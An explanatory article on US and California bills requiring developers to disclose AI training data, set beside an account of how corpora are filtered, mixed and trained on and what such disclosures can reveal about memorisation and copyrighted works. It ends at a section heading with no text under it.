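# US bills on disclosing AI training data, and what disclosure can reveal about what models learned

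## How training data becomes a model, and what a disclosure can say about it

Training data is the material a machine learning model learns from. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of it is text: web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and, increasingly, text generated by other models. Most developers don't disclose the details, and since 2023 members of the US Congress have introduced bills that would require them to report what they used.

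The effort to require disclosure of AI training data began with two bills, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* and the *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024*. According to the 2023 bill's findings, disclosure is meant to help copyright owners enforce their rights and to help users make informed decisions about foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The sponsors of a 2026 version also want companies to tell consumers and the Federal Trade Commission where their training data came from (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). How far disclosure can serve either aim depends on what happens to the data between its collection and the output a user reads.

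### From web pages to a corpus

The few developers who publish everything give the clearest view of the process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit. Ai2 began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. After extracting the text from the HTML, it used rules to remove spam and adult sites, documents that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and everything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents.

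Deduplication then removed three quarters of the remainder. Exact copies alone made up 67% of the remainder. The team next looked for near copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and then for long passages repeated in otherwise different documents. They kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near copies, so the web address recorded in the dataset may not belong to the site that first published the text.

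The next step is mixing, in which developers decide how much of each kind of material to use. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality. They then trained many tiny models, each on a different blend, fitted a formula to predict test scores from the blend, and picked the blend with the best predicted scores. Computer code made up about 1.5% of the tokens they had collected and 6.9% of the tokens they trained on. They also repeated the best web pages up to seven times and discarded the worst. Training used 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those they started with, though many of the documents removed were copies.

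Other developers follow much the same order. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes extraction, rules, deduplication and model-based quality filters for a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens. Some developers also filter for legal reasons. In *Apertus*, a report on an open Swiss model, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) checked which websites blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 and dropped those sites' pages from crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of their English data. *OPEN-1B* (2026) instead uses existing public datasets and relies on the cleaning that earlier teams had done. A list of sources that leaves out the filters and proportions therefore describes the raw material, which can differ a good deal from the final corpus.

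### Pretraining and the weights

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A program cuts the corpus into windows of a few thousand tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program compares this with the token that actually follows. The measure of error, called the loss, is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and the sum runs over the N tokens in a batch. The loss is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability. The program calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves it slightly that way, and goes on to the next batch.

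Training produces a model's weights, which are the numbers it computes with. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The weights of the largest take up 758 gigabytes, or some 379 billion numbers at two bytes each. They don't record which document changed which number. Each training step combines the effects of many documents, and later steps change the same numbers again. When the model answers a question, it uses the weights and doesn't consult any documents, so there is no stored link from an output to a source. A chatbot with web search can cite pages, but it fetches those pages while answering. Researchers can only estimate the link between an output and its training data afterwards, using methods called data attribution.

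The K2 Team pretrained that largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. In the Olmo 3 web data a token averages about 4.5 characters, and an English word with the space after it takes about six, so a novel of 100,000 words comes to about 133,000 tokens. That is roughly one part in 110 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus, or one part in 16 million if the developers repeat the novel seven times. The Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in the Olmo 3 mix equals about 19,000 such novels and makes up 0.04% of its tokens.

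A text that makes up a small share of the tokens can still have a large influence on some outputs. If the novel and a few reviews are the only texts that mention its heroine, whatever the model can produce about her comes from them.

### Post-training and synthetic data

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Later stages of training teach it to follow them. Ettinger and colleagues first trained their model on another 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material, much of it mathematics, code and worked reasoning. They then post-trained it in three steps. The model learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of answers in which one was better, and finally went through reinforcement learning, in which it attempted tasks and a scoring program rewarded success.

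Reinforcement learning is hard to describe by listing data sources, because the model writes most of the text it trains on at this stage. In *K2-Horizon*, the model works in a software sandbox, uses a search engine or talks with a simulated user. A verifier scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. To describe this stage usefully, a developer would have to report the tasks and scoring rules, which a list of websites or books would not include.

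Synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model produced, was once used mainly in post-training, but the K2 Team put about 10 trillion synthetic tokens into its pretraining data. Much of this text was written by other developers' models, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. The team did not verify most of it, reasoning that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens. Synthetic text also carries habits of the model that wrote it. GPT-OSS ended 73% of the programming tasks it wrote with "Good luck!" The team noticed and removed the phrase, but subtler habits are harder to notice.

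Synthetic text adds a step to tracing where training material came from. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion came from rephrasing web text. Each rephrased page has a human-written original, but searching the synthetic text for the original wording may find nothing. When a model writes from what it has learned, tracing the source requires examining that model's training data, which Qwen3's developers, for example, have not released.

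The boundary between pretraining and post-training is not firm either. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models that were trained from scratch in a single stage, on synthetic text alone, and that follow instructions without separate post-training. A disclosure rule that covered only pretraining, or only material from the web, would miss part of what shaped a model, and sometimes a very large part.

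### Memorisation and generalisation

A model memorises training text when it stores the text in a way that lets it reproduce it word for word or nearly so. For example, a model that recites the first page of a novel has probably memorised that page. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) defines generalisation as the use of underlying patterns in the training data to produce something new. A model generalises when it writes an original sonnet, for example.

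A model's output alone does not always show whether the model memorised it or produced it from more general knowledge. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training item that states the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that later prints those 31 digits may have stored them or may have done the arithmetic. The paper therefore defines memorisation by compression. A text to which a model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode with that model's help. The memorised part is the number of bits that the trained model saves compared with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻¹⁰, the trained model has memorised 50 bits about that sentence. The definition's weakness is that the result depends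 on the choice of reference model, but it does separate memorisation from general knowledge.

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, some on random strings, which have no pattern to generalise from. By this measure, the models could memorise at most about 3.6 bits per weight. On ordinary text, they memorised until they reached their capacity and then relied more on general patterns. The largest model had 1.5 billion weights, so applying the figure to larger ones is a guess. If it holds for the Olmo 3 model with 32 billion weights, that model could store about 14 gigabytes, while its corpus is about 26,000 gigabytes. Text cannot be compressed nearly that much, so most of the corpus cannot be in the weights verbatim, though particular passages can.

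Developers can also reduce memorisation during training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, into their corpus between 1 and 128 times. Their training method leaves about 2% of tokens out of the loss calculation, which breaks up long passages. This strongly suppressed verbatim recall, even of passages repeated 128 times. A developer can therefore train on a text many times and still produce a model that does not recite it.

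*Reason to Rote* (2025) traced the internal computations of models that had memorised some wrong answers, and found that memorisation built on the same mechanisms the models used to generalise. This suggests that memorised text may not sit in a separate part of the model where an auditor could look for it. The experiment used controlled reasoning tasks, so its findings are only suggestive for large commercial models.

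### Four levels of disclosure

A developer can report training data at four levels of detail.

- **Broad categories.** The Olmo 3 mix is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic documents and 6.9% code, with mathematics, scientific papers and encyclopedias making up the rest.
- **A list of sources or web domains.** *K2-Horizon* names 19 sources for its web collection, among them Wikipedia, StackExchange, PubMed Central and Common Crawl. "Common Crawl" alone covers billions of pages, so a list of domains would reveal far more. It would also be long: for their opt-out check, Hernández-Cano and colleagues started from the two million domains that contributed the most text.
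- **A list of individual works.** This would name each book, article or page. If every document counts as a work, the list for Olmo 3 would have 3.87 billion entries.
- **Access to the data itself.** Anyone can download Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, which holds over 9 trillion tokens.

Even when training data is available to download, outsiders need to check that they have the right version. Ai2 warns on the download page that the pool is the material before mixing, and directs people who want the data behind the models to a separate 6-trillion-token set. *OPEN-1B* also makes the order of the training text reproducible from a single starting number, so an outsider can work out which text the model learned from at each point in training.

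Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, divide disclosure somewhat differently, into descriptions of data and access to it. Their scheme includes a query service, which falls between a list of works and full access. Someone submits a document and is told whether it is in the data, so a novelist could check for one book without the developer publishing anything else. They found that existing transparency policies required only descriptions, not a query service. They also note that outsiders can hardly check a description by questioning the finished model, so somebody with access to the data would have to confirm it.

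### Four questions

People who ask what is in a model's training data may be after quite different things:

- Was this work used?
- What did the model learn from it?
- Why does the model behave as it does?
- Which material produced this output?

A list of the works in a dataset, or a search of the data, can in principle show whether a developer used a particular work. This is harder in practice because a novel may be absent as a book but present in long quotations or in a pirated copy under another title. The model's output cannot settle the question either, since Shen and colleagues cite research in which models generated specific passages verbatim that were not in their training data.

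What a model learned from a work is how the model would differ if the developers had left that work out and changed nothing else. Memorised passages are the easiest part of that difference to demonstrate. A slight shift in style, or a fact that forty other documents also state, is much harder to trace to a single work.

A model's behaviour depends on its data sources, how much of each is used, the training method and the post-training. Two companies could therefore publish the same list of sources and sell models that behave very differently. Shen and colleagues argue that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can give some examples more weight than others during training.

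The lack of a link between a model's weights and its training documents is most limiting when someone wants to trace a particular output to its origin. If a chatbot summarises the plot of a novel, the summary may draw on the book, reviews of it, an encyclopedia article, or another model's paraphrase of any of these. It also depends on the millions of unrelated pages from which the model learned to write summaries.

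## The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 and its 2026 version

On 22 December 2023 two House Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Anna Eshoo of California, introduced H.R. 6881, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023. The bill leaves most of the detail to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. The FTC would have nine months to write rules on what providers of foundation models must disclose, and the rules would apply 90 days later. The FTC would have to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office.

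The bill text published by the U.S. Congress opens with findings that give two reasons for the rules. The first is copyright, for which the findings cite a lawsuit against GitHub over its coding assistant and two against Stability AI over its image generator. The second is that people have received inaccurate or biased output on matters such as health, loans and housing, which the findings attribute partly to limited training data and a lack of disclosure about it. Five days after the bill was introduced, The New York Times also sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles, according to Nextgov's *Bill sets transparency standards for AI models, including use of copyrighted material* (2024).

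In their announcement, published in the Falls Church News-Press as *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill* (2023), the sponsors promised copyright owners information to help them decide whether to take action. Beyer also argued that users could better judge whether to trust a model if they knew how it was built and what information it "bases its results on".

### The nine kinds of information

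The FTC "shall consider" requiring nine kinds of information, four of which concern training data. The other five are the model's purposes, risks and version history; the company's efforts to follow federal risk-management guidelines; the model's performance on benchmarks, including its handling of ten sensitive subjects such as medicine and elections; the computing power it needs; and anything else the FTC finds necessary. The bill defines training data as the data on which the model "was trained" and doesn't limit this to pretraining, so the rules could cover example conversations, human ratings and synthetic text.

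The first data item is the sources of the training data, along with whether the company collects and keeps data during inference (while people use the model). For example, a chatbot provider might have to report whether it stores users' conversations. The same item includes "information necessary to assist copyright owners" and holders of data licences in enforcing their rights. A novelist who wants to sue needs evidence that the company copied her novel, and a list of sources that only says "books" or "Common Crawl" would not provide it. Read literally, this phrase is the most demanding in either version of the bill because it calls for a list of individual works, or at least a service that lets people search for one, though the FTC would decide what information is necessary.

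The next item is a description of the data's size and composition, including languages and broad demographic information. "Composition" could mean the share of the data from each kind of source, but the bill doesn't say so explicitly.

A third item is data governance, including how the company edited or filtered the data. Olmo 3 showed that filtering can matter more than the list of sources. Filtering can also help explain a model's weaknesses. For example, a filter that removes sexual content may also remove health advice, and an outsider who knows the filtering rule can test the model for that gap.

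The last data item is how the company labelled the data and checked that the labels were valid. Most pretraining text needs no labels, so this item matters more for captioned images and for the ratings that guide post-training. If the raters prefer confident answers, the model may learn to sound confident even when it is wrong. A report on how the company instructed and checked its raters could help researchers look for such effects.

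*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) compared six government policies with a list of 100 things a developer could disclose. The bill matched 20. Ten of those concerned the resources that go into building a model, more than in any other policy examined; the EU AI Act had nine, out of 30 matches overall. The bill's matches included filtering, copyrighted material and data licences. None of the six policies covered access to the data, whether by download or by query. The comparison somewhat overstates what the bill would require, because it counts items that the FTC would only have to consider.

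### What the 2023 bill could leave out

The FTC could consider an item and then decide not to require it. The bill obliges the agency to set some standard on training data, but a rule requiring only broad categories would arguably meet that obligation. The FTC would also decide which information companies must publish and which they need only submit to the agency. Published information would appear on the company's website and, in much the same form, on a central FTC site. If the FTC required a list of works but kept it private, copyright owners would be no better informed.

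The rules would apply to anyone who provides a foundation model that generates over 100,000 outputs a month or has over 30,000 monthly users, including people who reach it through another company's product. These thresholds are low, since 100,000 outputs a month is little more than two a minute.

The definition of a foundation model narrows the bill's scope considerably. The model must learn from broad data and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It generally must have at least a billion parameters (weights) and use self-supervision, which means learning from the data itself without human labels. Even a widely used model is covered only if it also performs well, or can easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could pose a "serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health and safety.

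The risk condition closely follows the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed two months earlier. The order defined "dual-use foundation models" as those with at least tens of billions of parameters and similar dangerous capabilities, and gave examples such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Beyer and Eshoo lowered the minimum to a billion parameters and left out the examples. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

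A danger test, though sensible in weapons policy, is a poor fit for copyright. Two of the three lawsuits in the bill's findings concern an image generator, and its maker could argue that drawing pictures poses no serious risk to national security or public safety. If the FTC or a court agreed, the rules would not cover the model. The definition could still be read to cover it, because it includes models that someone could easily modify and risks that only "could" arise. A provider also could not escape the definition by adding safeguards against dangerous uses. Even so, a photographer's chance of learning anything would depend on whether the model could be dangerous, which is unrelated to whether its developer used her photographs.

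In May 2024, Beyer applied the bill to a dispute over Sky, a voice in an OpenAI assistant. The actor Scarlett Johansson had complained that Sky was so similar to her own voice that her closest friends could not tell the difference, and OpenAI replied that the voice belonged to another actress. ARLnow's *Beyer Bill Would Answer Questions About Possible Use Of Scarlett Johansson’s Voice* quotes Beyer as saying that the bill "would ensure that those questions are answered". *On heels of OpenAI scandal, Congressman Beyer files transparency bill* (Pope, 2024) also quotes him as saying that transparency would let people tell which actor OpenAI had used.

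The bill's text supports a weaker claim. The performer's name would become public under the bill only if the FTC required sources in enough detail to identify her and published that information despite her interest in privacy. The model behind the voice would also have to meet the risk condition. It might, since voice cloning can do serious harm, as in the robocalls Beyer mentioned that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. But the other actress's name would show only whose recordings OpenAI used, not whether OpenAI had chosen her because she sounded like Johansson.

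Breaking the rules would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, and the FTC could seek penalties under existing law. The bill gives copyright owners no right to sue over a missing or false disclosure, and it requires no audit. An owner who suspected a company had left something out could complain to the FTC or bring an ordinary copyright case.

### The 2026 version

H.R. 6881 lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. On 26 March 2026 Beyer introduced a successor, H.R. 8094, with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), Beyer described many conversations with the companies that build foundation models and an effort to "minimize objections". He said he did not want companies to give away "their secret sauce" but thought the public could have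 some insight into how they train and test their models.

The text of U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) keeps the FTC in charge and changes much of the rest.

| Provision | H.R. 6881 (2023) | H.R. 8094 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| List of information | FTC must consider nine items | FTC must include eight items in its rules |
| Sources of data | Sources, including personal data collection | "Sufficiently detailed summary" of sources, and how the company collects data |
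| Help for copyright owners | Information they need to enforce their rights | None |
| Size and composition | Description, including broad demographic and language information | "Broad description", including types of demographic and language information |
| Editing and filtering | Explicit part of data governance | No explicit mention; "data governance procedures" only |
| Labelling | Method, and how the company checked it | None |
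| Data collected during inference | Included | Included |
| Model documentation | Purposes, risks, past edits, version, release date | The same, plus knowledge cutoff, incident monitoring and supported languages |
| Alignment with standards | NIST framework or similar federal standard | The same, or a company's own specification of how its model should behave |
| Benchmark results | Included, with ten sensitive subjects | Included, with twelve |
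| Computing power | Included | Included |
| Other information | Anything the FTC finds necessary | No such item |
| Thresholds | Over 100,000 monthly outputs or 30,000 monthly users | Over 10 million monthly users or downloads, or over 10²⁶ training operations |
| Risk test | Every covered model must meet it | Enough by itself to bring a model under the rules |
| Open-source models | FTC considers alternative rules | Exempt if "fully open-source" |
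| Redactions | No provision | For security, public safety or compliance with federal law, with a brief reason |
| System cards | No provision | Can count as compliance |
| Findings on copyright | Included | None |
| Officials the FTC must consult | NIST, OSTP, Register of Copyrights | NIST, OSTP, Secretary of Commerce |
| Deadline for rules | Nine months | One year |
| Funding for the FTC | $10 million in 2025, then $3 million a year | None authorised |

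The mandatory list is the main gain for transparency, because the FTC could no longer decide that, for example, the size of a dataset was not worth reporting. But the FTC would still decide which of the eight items companies had to publish and which they could submit privately. The bill gives two examples of information that need not be public, sensitive personal data and information that would compromise a model's cybersecurity, but does not limit the FTC to those.

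The standard for sources is also unclear. The bill does not define a "sufficiently detailed summary" or specify what purpose the detail must serve. Under the 2023 text, a disclosure could be judged by whether it helped a copyright owner enforce a copyright. Without that test, a company could argue that a summary is sufficient if it gives an ordinary customer a general idea of the data. The FTC could adopt a stricter reading, since the bill directs it to improve the transparency of training data and the eight items are a minimum. It could also restore disclosure of filtering and labelling by requiring companies to cover them under data governance. But a company could instead describe its data governance by explaining who approves new datasets, and leave out what its filters remove.

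The 2026 bill drops the copyright provisions, but *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, still describes the information as useful to artists and creators, who have "very limited insight into training data". A summary could be useful to them if it named particular publishers or websites, but the bill doesn't require that. ARLnow reported that the Authors Guild and Universal Music endorsed the 2023 bill. The 2026 announcement lists neither, but does list the performers' union SAG-AFTRA.

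Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that the new bill seemed designed to create "further avenues for litigation" against AI. That overstates the bill's effect, because it gives nobody a new right to sue, and a vague summary of training data would be of little use to a plaintiff. Levine's prediction would be more plausible if the FTC required detailed summaries, because lawyers could search them for their clients' works.

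### Who the new rules would cover

The new bill appears to target only the largest providers, since its threshold is 10 million monthly users. Its computing threshold is also high. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model, which has some 379 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens took at most about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of that threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

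The capability test could cover far more companies. Under the 2023 bill, a model had to meet both the risk condition and a usage threshold. Under the 2026 bill, the risk condition is enough by itself. It is also broader, because the risk need only be "significant" and can be to consumer protection or civil rights. Most capable chatbots can screen job applications, and a model that screens them unfairly puts civil rights at risk, so a provider with a few thousand users might fall under the rules. Small and new businesses would get a three-month grace period and meetings with an FTC expert. The FTC would have to give any company at least 14 days' notice that the rules cover it before acting against it.

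An apparent drafting error could make it difficult for the FTC to narrow the capability test by regulation. The clause on updating thresholds still lets the FTC change "the number of monthly output instances" in the first test, which was a 100,000-output threshold in an earlier draft. The first test is now the capability test, which contains no number to change. The timetable is also odd because the FTC's report to Congress on enforcing the rules is due on the same day as the rules themselves, three months before anyone has to follow them.

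Companies that build on another covered model would only have to link to the original developer's disclosures and describe any significant changes of their own. This is sensible, because a company that uses a model through a paid API usually knows little about its training data. But hundreds of products could then rely on the same vague summary.

The exemption for "fully open-source" models, a term also undefined in the bill, could matter more. If the term requires developers to publish their training data, as Ai2 has for Olmo 3, the public loses little. If published weights and a permissive licence are enough, the exemption would cover models such as Qwen3, whose training data is not public. The public would then also lack information about what went into models that other developers train on Qwen3's text.

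Several of the new provisions resemble those in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a similar rule on system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Under both texts, a system card satisfies the disclosure requirement only if it contains the required information. H.R. 8094 would also require disclosures about training data, which SB 53's transparency reports do not have to cover.

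California also lets companies redact trade secrets, while the federal bill mentions only security, public safety and compliance with federal law as grounds for redaction. The federal rule is stricter on paper, because many developers regard their data mix as a trade secret, but a company that has to publish only a summary may have nothing to redact. Unlike H.R. 8094, California also requires companies to keep the unredacted version for five years, which would help an investigator later.

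### A data entry that would arguably comply

Suppose that an imaginary company, Northfield, runs a chatbot called Heron with 40 million monthly users. It is not open-source, so the 2026 rules would apply. If the FTC repeated the bill's wording in its rules without adding detail, the part of Heron's system card on data might read like this:

> We trained Heron on public web pages from our own crawler and public archives; books and journals licensed from publishers; public computer code; contractors' answers and ratings; and AI-generated text. We keep users' conversations for 30 days and train on them unless the user opts out. The data contains more than 10 trillion tokens, about 70% of them in English and the rest in over 90 languages. It includes writing by and about people of many ages, nationalities and religions, but we do not record individual authors' demographics. A review team approves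 each new source, and automated tools remove duplicates, some personal information and material that breaches our policies. Heron's knowledge cutoff is March 2026.

The entry covers each of the bill's requirements on data, from collection to governance. The knowledge cutoff, roughly the date after which the model has little or no training data, falls under the item on documentation. A critic could reply that "public web pages" names a category of sources without summarizing them, let alone in sufficient detail. The FTC would have to settle that in its rules, and if it didn't, Northfield would have a reasonable defence.

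Set against the four questions people ask about training data, the entry does the following:

| Question | Does the entry answer it? |
|---|---|
| Was this work used? | Almost never. It names no book, publisher or website. The cutoff makes a work from after March 2026 unlikely, but not impossible, since later conversations or ratings could include it. |
| What did the model learn from it? | No. |
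| Why does the model behave as it does? | Slightly. The share of English is a possible reason for weaker answers in other languages, and the cutoff may explain mistakes about recent events. |
| Which material produced this output? | No. |

A stricter FTC could require Northfield to name the publishers it had paid and list the thousand websites that contributed the most text. A newspaper that found its site on the list might have good grounds to ask for more detail, but it would not know which of its articles had passed the filters. A novelist whose book was crawled from a pirate site outside the top thousand would not learn from these disclosures that the book had been collected.

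## The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024 and the bills that followed it

The other original bill, the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act (H.R. 7913), deals only with copyright and would send reports to the US Copyright Office instead of the FTC. Adam Schiff, then a Democratic representative from California, introduced it on 9 April 2024. The bill lapsed in January 2025, but Schiff moved to the Senate and has since backed two bills on the same problem, the CLEAR Act and the TRAIN Act. The CLEAR Act keeps the public report but narrows the works it must cover, while the TRAIN Act drops the public report. Both changes are relevant to a dispute over whether anyone can list the copyrighted works in a training dataset.

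### What H.R. 7913 would require

The *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would require anyone who creates or significantly alters a training dataset used to build a generative AI system for consumers to send a notice to the Register of Copyrights. The notice would have to include a "sufficiently detailed summary of any copyrighted works" in the dataset and, if the dataset is publicly available online, its web address. Someone who altered a dataset would summarise only the works they used to alter it. The Register would keep every notice in a public online database.

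The bill would require a summary of the copyrighted works in a dataset and the dataset's web address, though people often describe it as requiring a list of every work with its own address. A company with a private dataset would give no address. The summary also need not name each work. "Forty million articles from 3,000 English-language newspapers" summarises copyrighted works, and so does a list of forty million headlines. The Register would write the regulations and could require the headlines, but the bill itself does not require them.

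For a new system, the notice would be due at least 30 days before consumers could use it. The bill also covers every system that consumers could use before the law took effect, including, on a literal reading, ones the developer has since withdrawn. Notices for these earlier systems would be due within 30 days of the effective date. But the Register would have 180 days from that date to issue the regulations, so some companies might have to file five months before they learned how much detail was sufficient.

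Another problem with making the dataset's creator responsible is that the creator might not know when a notice is due. If another company built a chatbot on Ai2's public Dolma 3 Pool, Ai2 would have to notify the Copyright Office 30 days before the launch, even if it didn't know about the launch. The company would also have to file if it changed the pool significantly, but only about the works it used to make the change. Filtering adds no works, so a company that removed nine tenths of a public dataset might have nothing to report, unless the Register treated the result as a new dataset.

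The bill has no minimum size for companies or models, so it would cover a hobbyist's public image generator. It would not cover a system designed only for businesses or a model that a film studio built for its own staff.

The penalty for failing to comply is "not less than $5,000", with no stated maximum. The bill doesn't specify who would impose the penalty or whether it applies to each notice, each day or each missing work. If fined only the minimum, a large developer could treat it as a small fee for keeping its data secret. A small developer couldn't estimate the most it might owe. The bill would not give copyright owners a right to sue over a missing notice.

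### Why most of the web would count

H.R. 7913 defines a copyrighted work as any work that US copyright law protects. Copyright begins when an author fixes an original work in tangible form, such as by saving it on a computer, and doesn't require registration, as the California Chamber of Commerce pointed out in a letter for an industry coalition (CalChamber, 2025). Most blog posts, holiday photographs, product reviews and forum comments therefore qualify. Wikipedia articles also qualify, because their open licence lets people use them but leaves the copyright in place. The main exceptions are old works whose copyright has expired, documents written by federal employees, bare facts, and phrases too short to be original.

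Synthetic text is probably another exception. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, reports that a federal appeals court held in 2025 that only works by human authors can be copyrighted. A developer might therefore leave synthetic text out of its notice, even if a model produced it by rephrasing someone's web page. The page's owner could reply that a close paraphrase still contains protected parts of the original, and the Register would have to decide how to treat the paraphrase.

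If the Register did require an entry for every work, the notices would be very large. An entry of 100 bytes has room for a web address, or for a title and an author's name. At that size, a notice listing a billion documents would take up 100 gigabytes, and a person reading one entry a second without stopping would need almost 32 years to finish it. The final Olmo 3 mix has 3.87 billion documents, so its notice would take up 387 gigabytes.

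The notice's size would be manageable, because nobody would read it from beginning to end. A laptop can store and search a 100-gigabyte file, and the Olmo 3 notice would be about 1.5% of the size of the text it described. A coarser list would be smaller. For example, the two million web domains in the Apertus opt-out check would take up 200 megabytes.

The difficulty of preparing a notice depends more on what each entry must contain than on the number of entries. A crawler records the address where it found a page, but not who wrote the page, whether that person still owns the copyright, or whether the page was itself a copy. One page can also hold several works with different owners, such as an article, a photograph and fifty comments. H.R. 7913 doesn't explicitly require owners' names, and its definition is so wide that a developer could list every document it had without deciding which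 ones were copyrighted. Such a notice would be enormous, but a program could produce most of it. The task is harder when a bill covers only some works, because the developer has to work out which ones.

### The California argument over listing works

California's legislature spent two years on AB 412, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, introduced in February 2025. The bill would have applied to developers whose models Californians could use. According to the official summaries on the bill's page, CalMatters' *AB 412* (2026), an early version would have required developers to document every copyrighted work they trained on and its owner, and to give any owner who asked a complete list of that owner's works within seven days. Later versions covered only works registered or indexed with the Copyright Office and sound recordings from before 15 February 1972, which have separate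 federal protection.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, opposed the bill throughout. In an article that Techdirt republished as *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), EFF argued that developers can't check which of their documents are registered, because the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works. Many owners can also register a work without depositing a copy that the public can see. A software company, for example, can register its code and keep it secret. Images on the open web may be registered, under a Creative Commons licence or in the public domain, and often nothing on the page shows which.

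An industry coalition that included CalChamber raised further difficulties, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). Some people use the copyright symbol without registering, and others register without using the symbol. Registration records don't necessarily identify the current owner, and those from before 1978 are scattered across archives. Anyone can search the Copyright Office's online catalogue by title, name or registration number, but that is of little help to a developer with a billion untitled pages of text.

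EFF also argued in its letter to the committee (EFF, 2026) that the cost of compliance would strengthen the largest companies, because only they could afford to attempt it. BSA, a software industry group, objected that the bill would apply to businesses that only customise and deploy other companies' models.

Supporters replied that developers could know much more about their data than they admitted. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition called it a "false narrative" that developers don't know what they used, since basic data engineering produces records of this as a by-product. That is persuasive for sources and file names, and Ai2 and the K2 Team have shown that developers can keep good records of both. But it doesn't answer EFF's point about registration, because a developer can't tell from a file whether the work's copyright is registered.

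A better reply was that the developer doesn't need to identify every owner if each owner comes forward with a work. At a hearing on 8 June 2026, Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, testified that software for finding identical or very similar files was already common (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Researchers published the original method in 1993, and storage companies such as Dell and NetApp now sell products that use it. For text, a program typically splits each document into short overlapping runs of words, turns each run into a number, and keeps a small selection of these numbers as a "fingerprint". Two documents that share many of these numbers are probably near copies. Developers use similar methods to remove duplicates from their own datasets, so it would be hard for them to argue that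 the technique fails on billions of documents.

Bauer-Kahan described an earlier hearing at which a nonprofit searched public training datasets for photographs of the legislators and got answers almost instantly. Private datasets may be less well organised, which could make them slower to search.

Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made the more careful technical objection that a fingerprint has to be specific enough to identify one work but loose enough to still match it after changes, and those aims conflict. A fingerprint that is too strict will miss a novel that the developer split into chapters, and one that is too loose will match a review that quotes the novel at length. No single method handles text, pictures, audio and code, either. These are good reasons to expect errors, but they don't make the search impossible. The industry coalition added that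 a match in the stored data doesn't establish that the developer trained on the work, because developers discard much of what they collect. The Olmo 3 team, for example, discarded most of its web documents, so an author could find a work in the raw crawl that isn't in the final training mix.

The creators also argued that the answer matters because they may need it to prove copying. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), explains that two people can each own the copyright in nearly identical works if they created them independently. An illustrator who finds that a model produces pictures much like hers therefore can't win on similarity alone. She needs direct evidence of copying, or evidence that the developer had access to her work, which is hard for a little-known artist to get without an expensive lawsuit. Bauer-Kahan told the June hearing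 that Taylor Swift could afford to sue to find out and that the artists in the room could not. EFF's article had answered that copyright owners "have no problem" suing, but its example was content companies, which have larger legal budgets than most illustrators.

### How AB 412 changed and died

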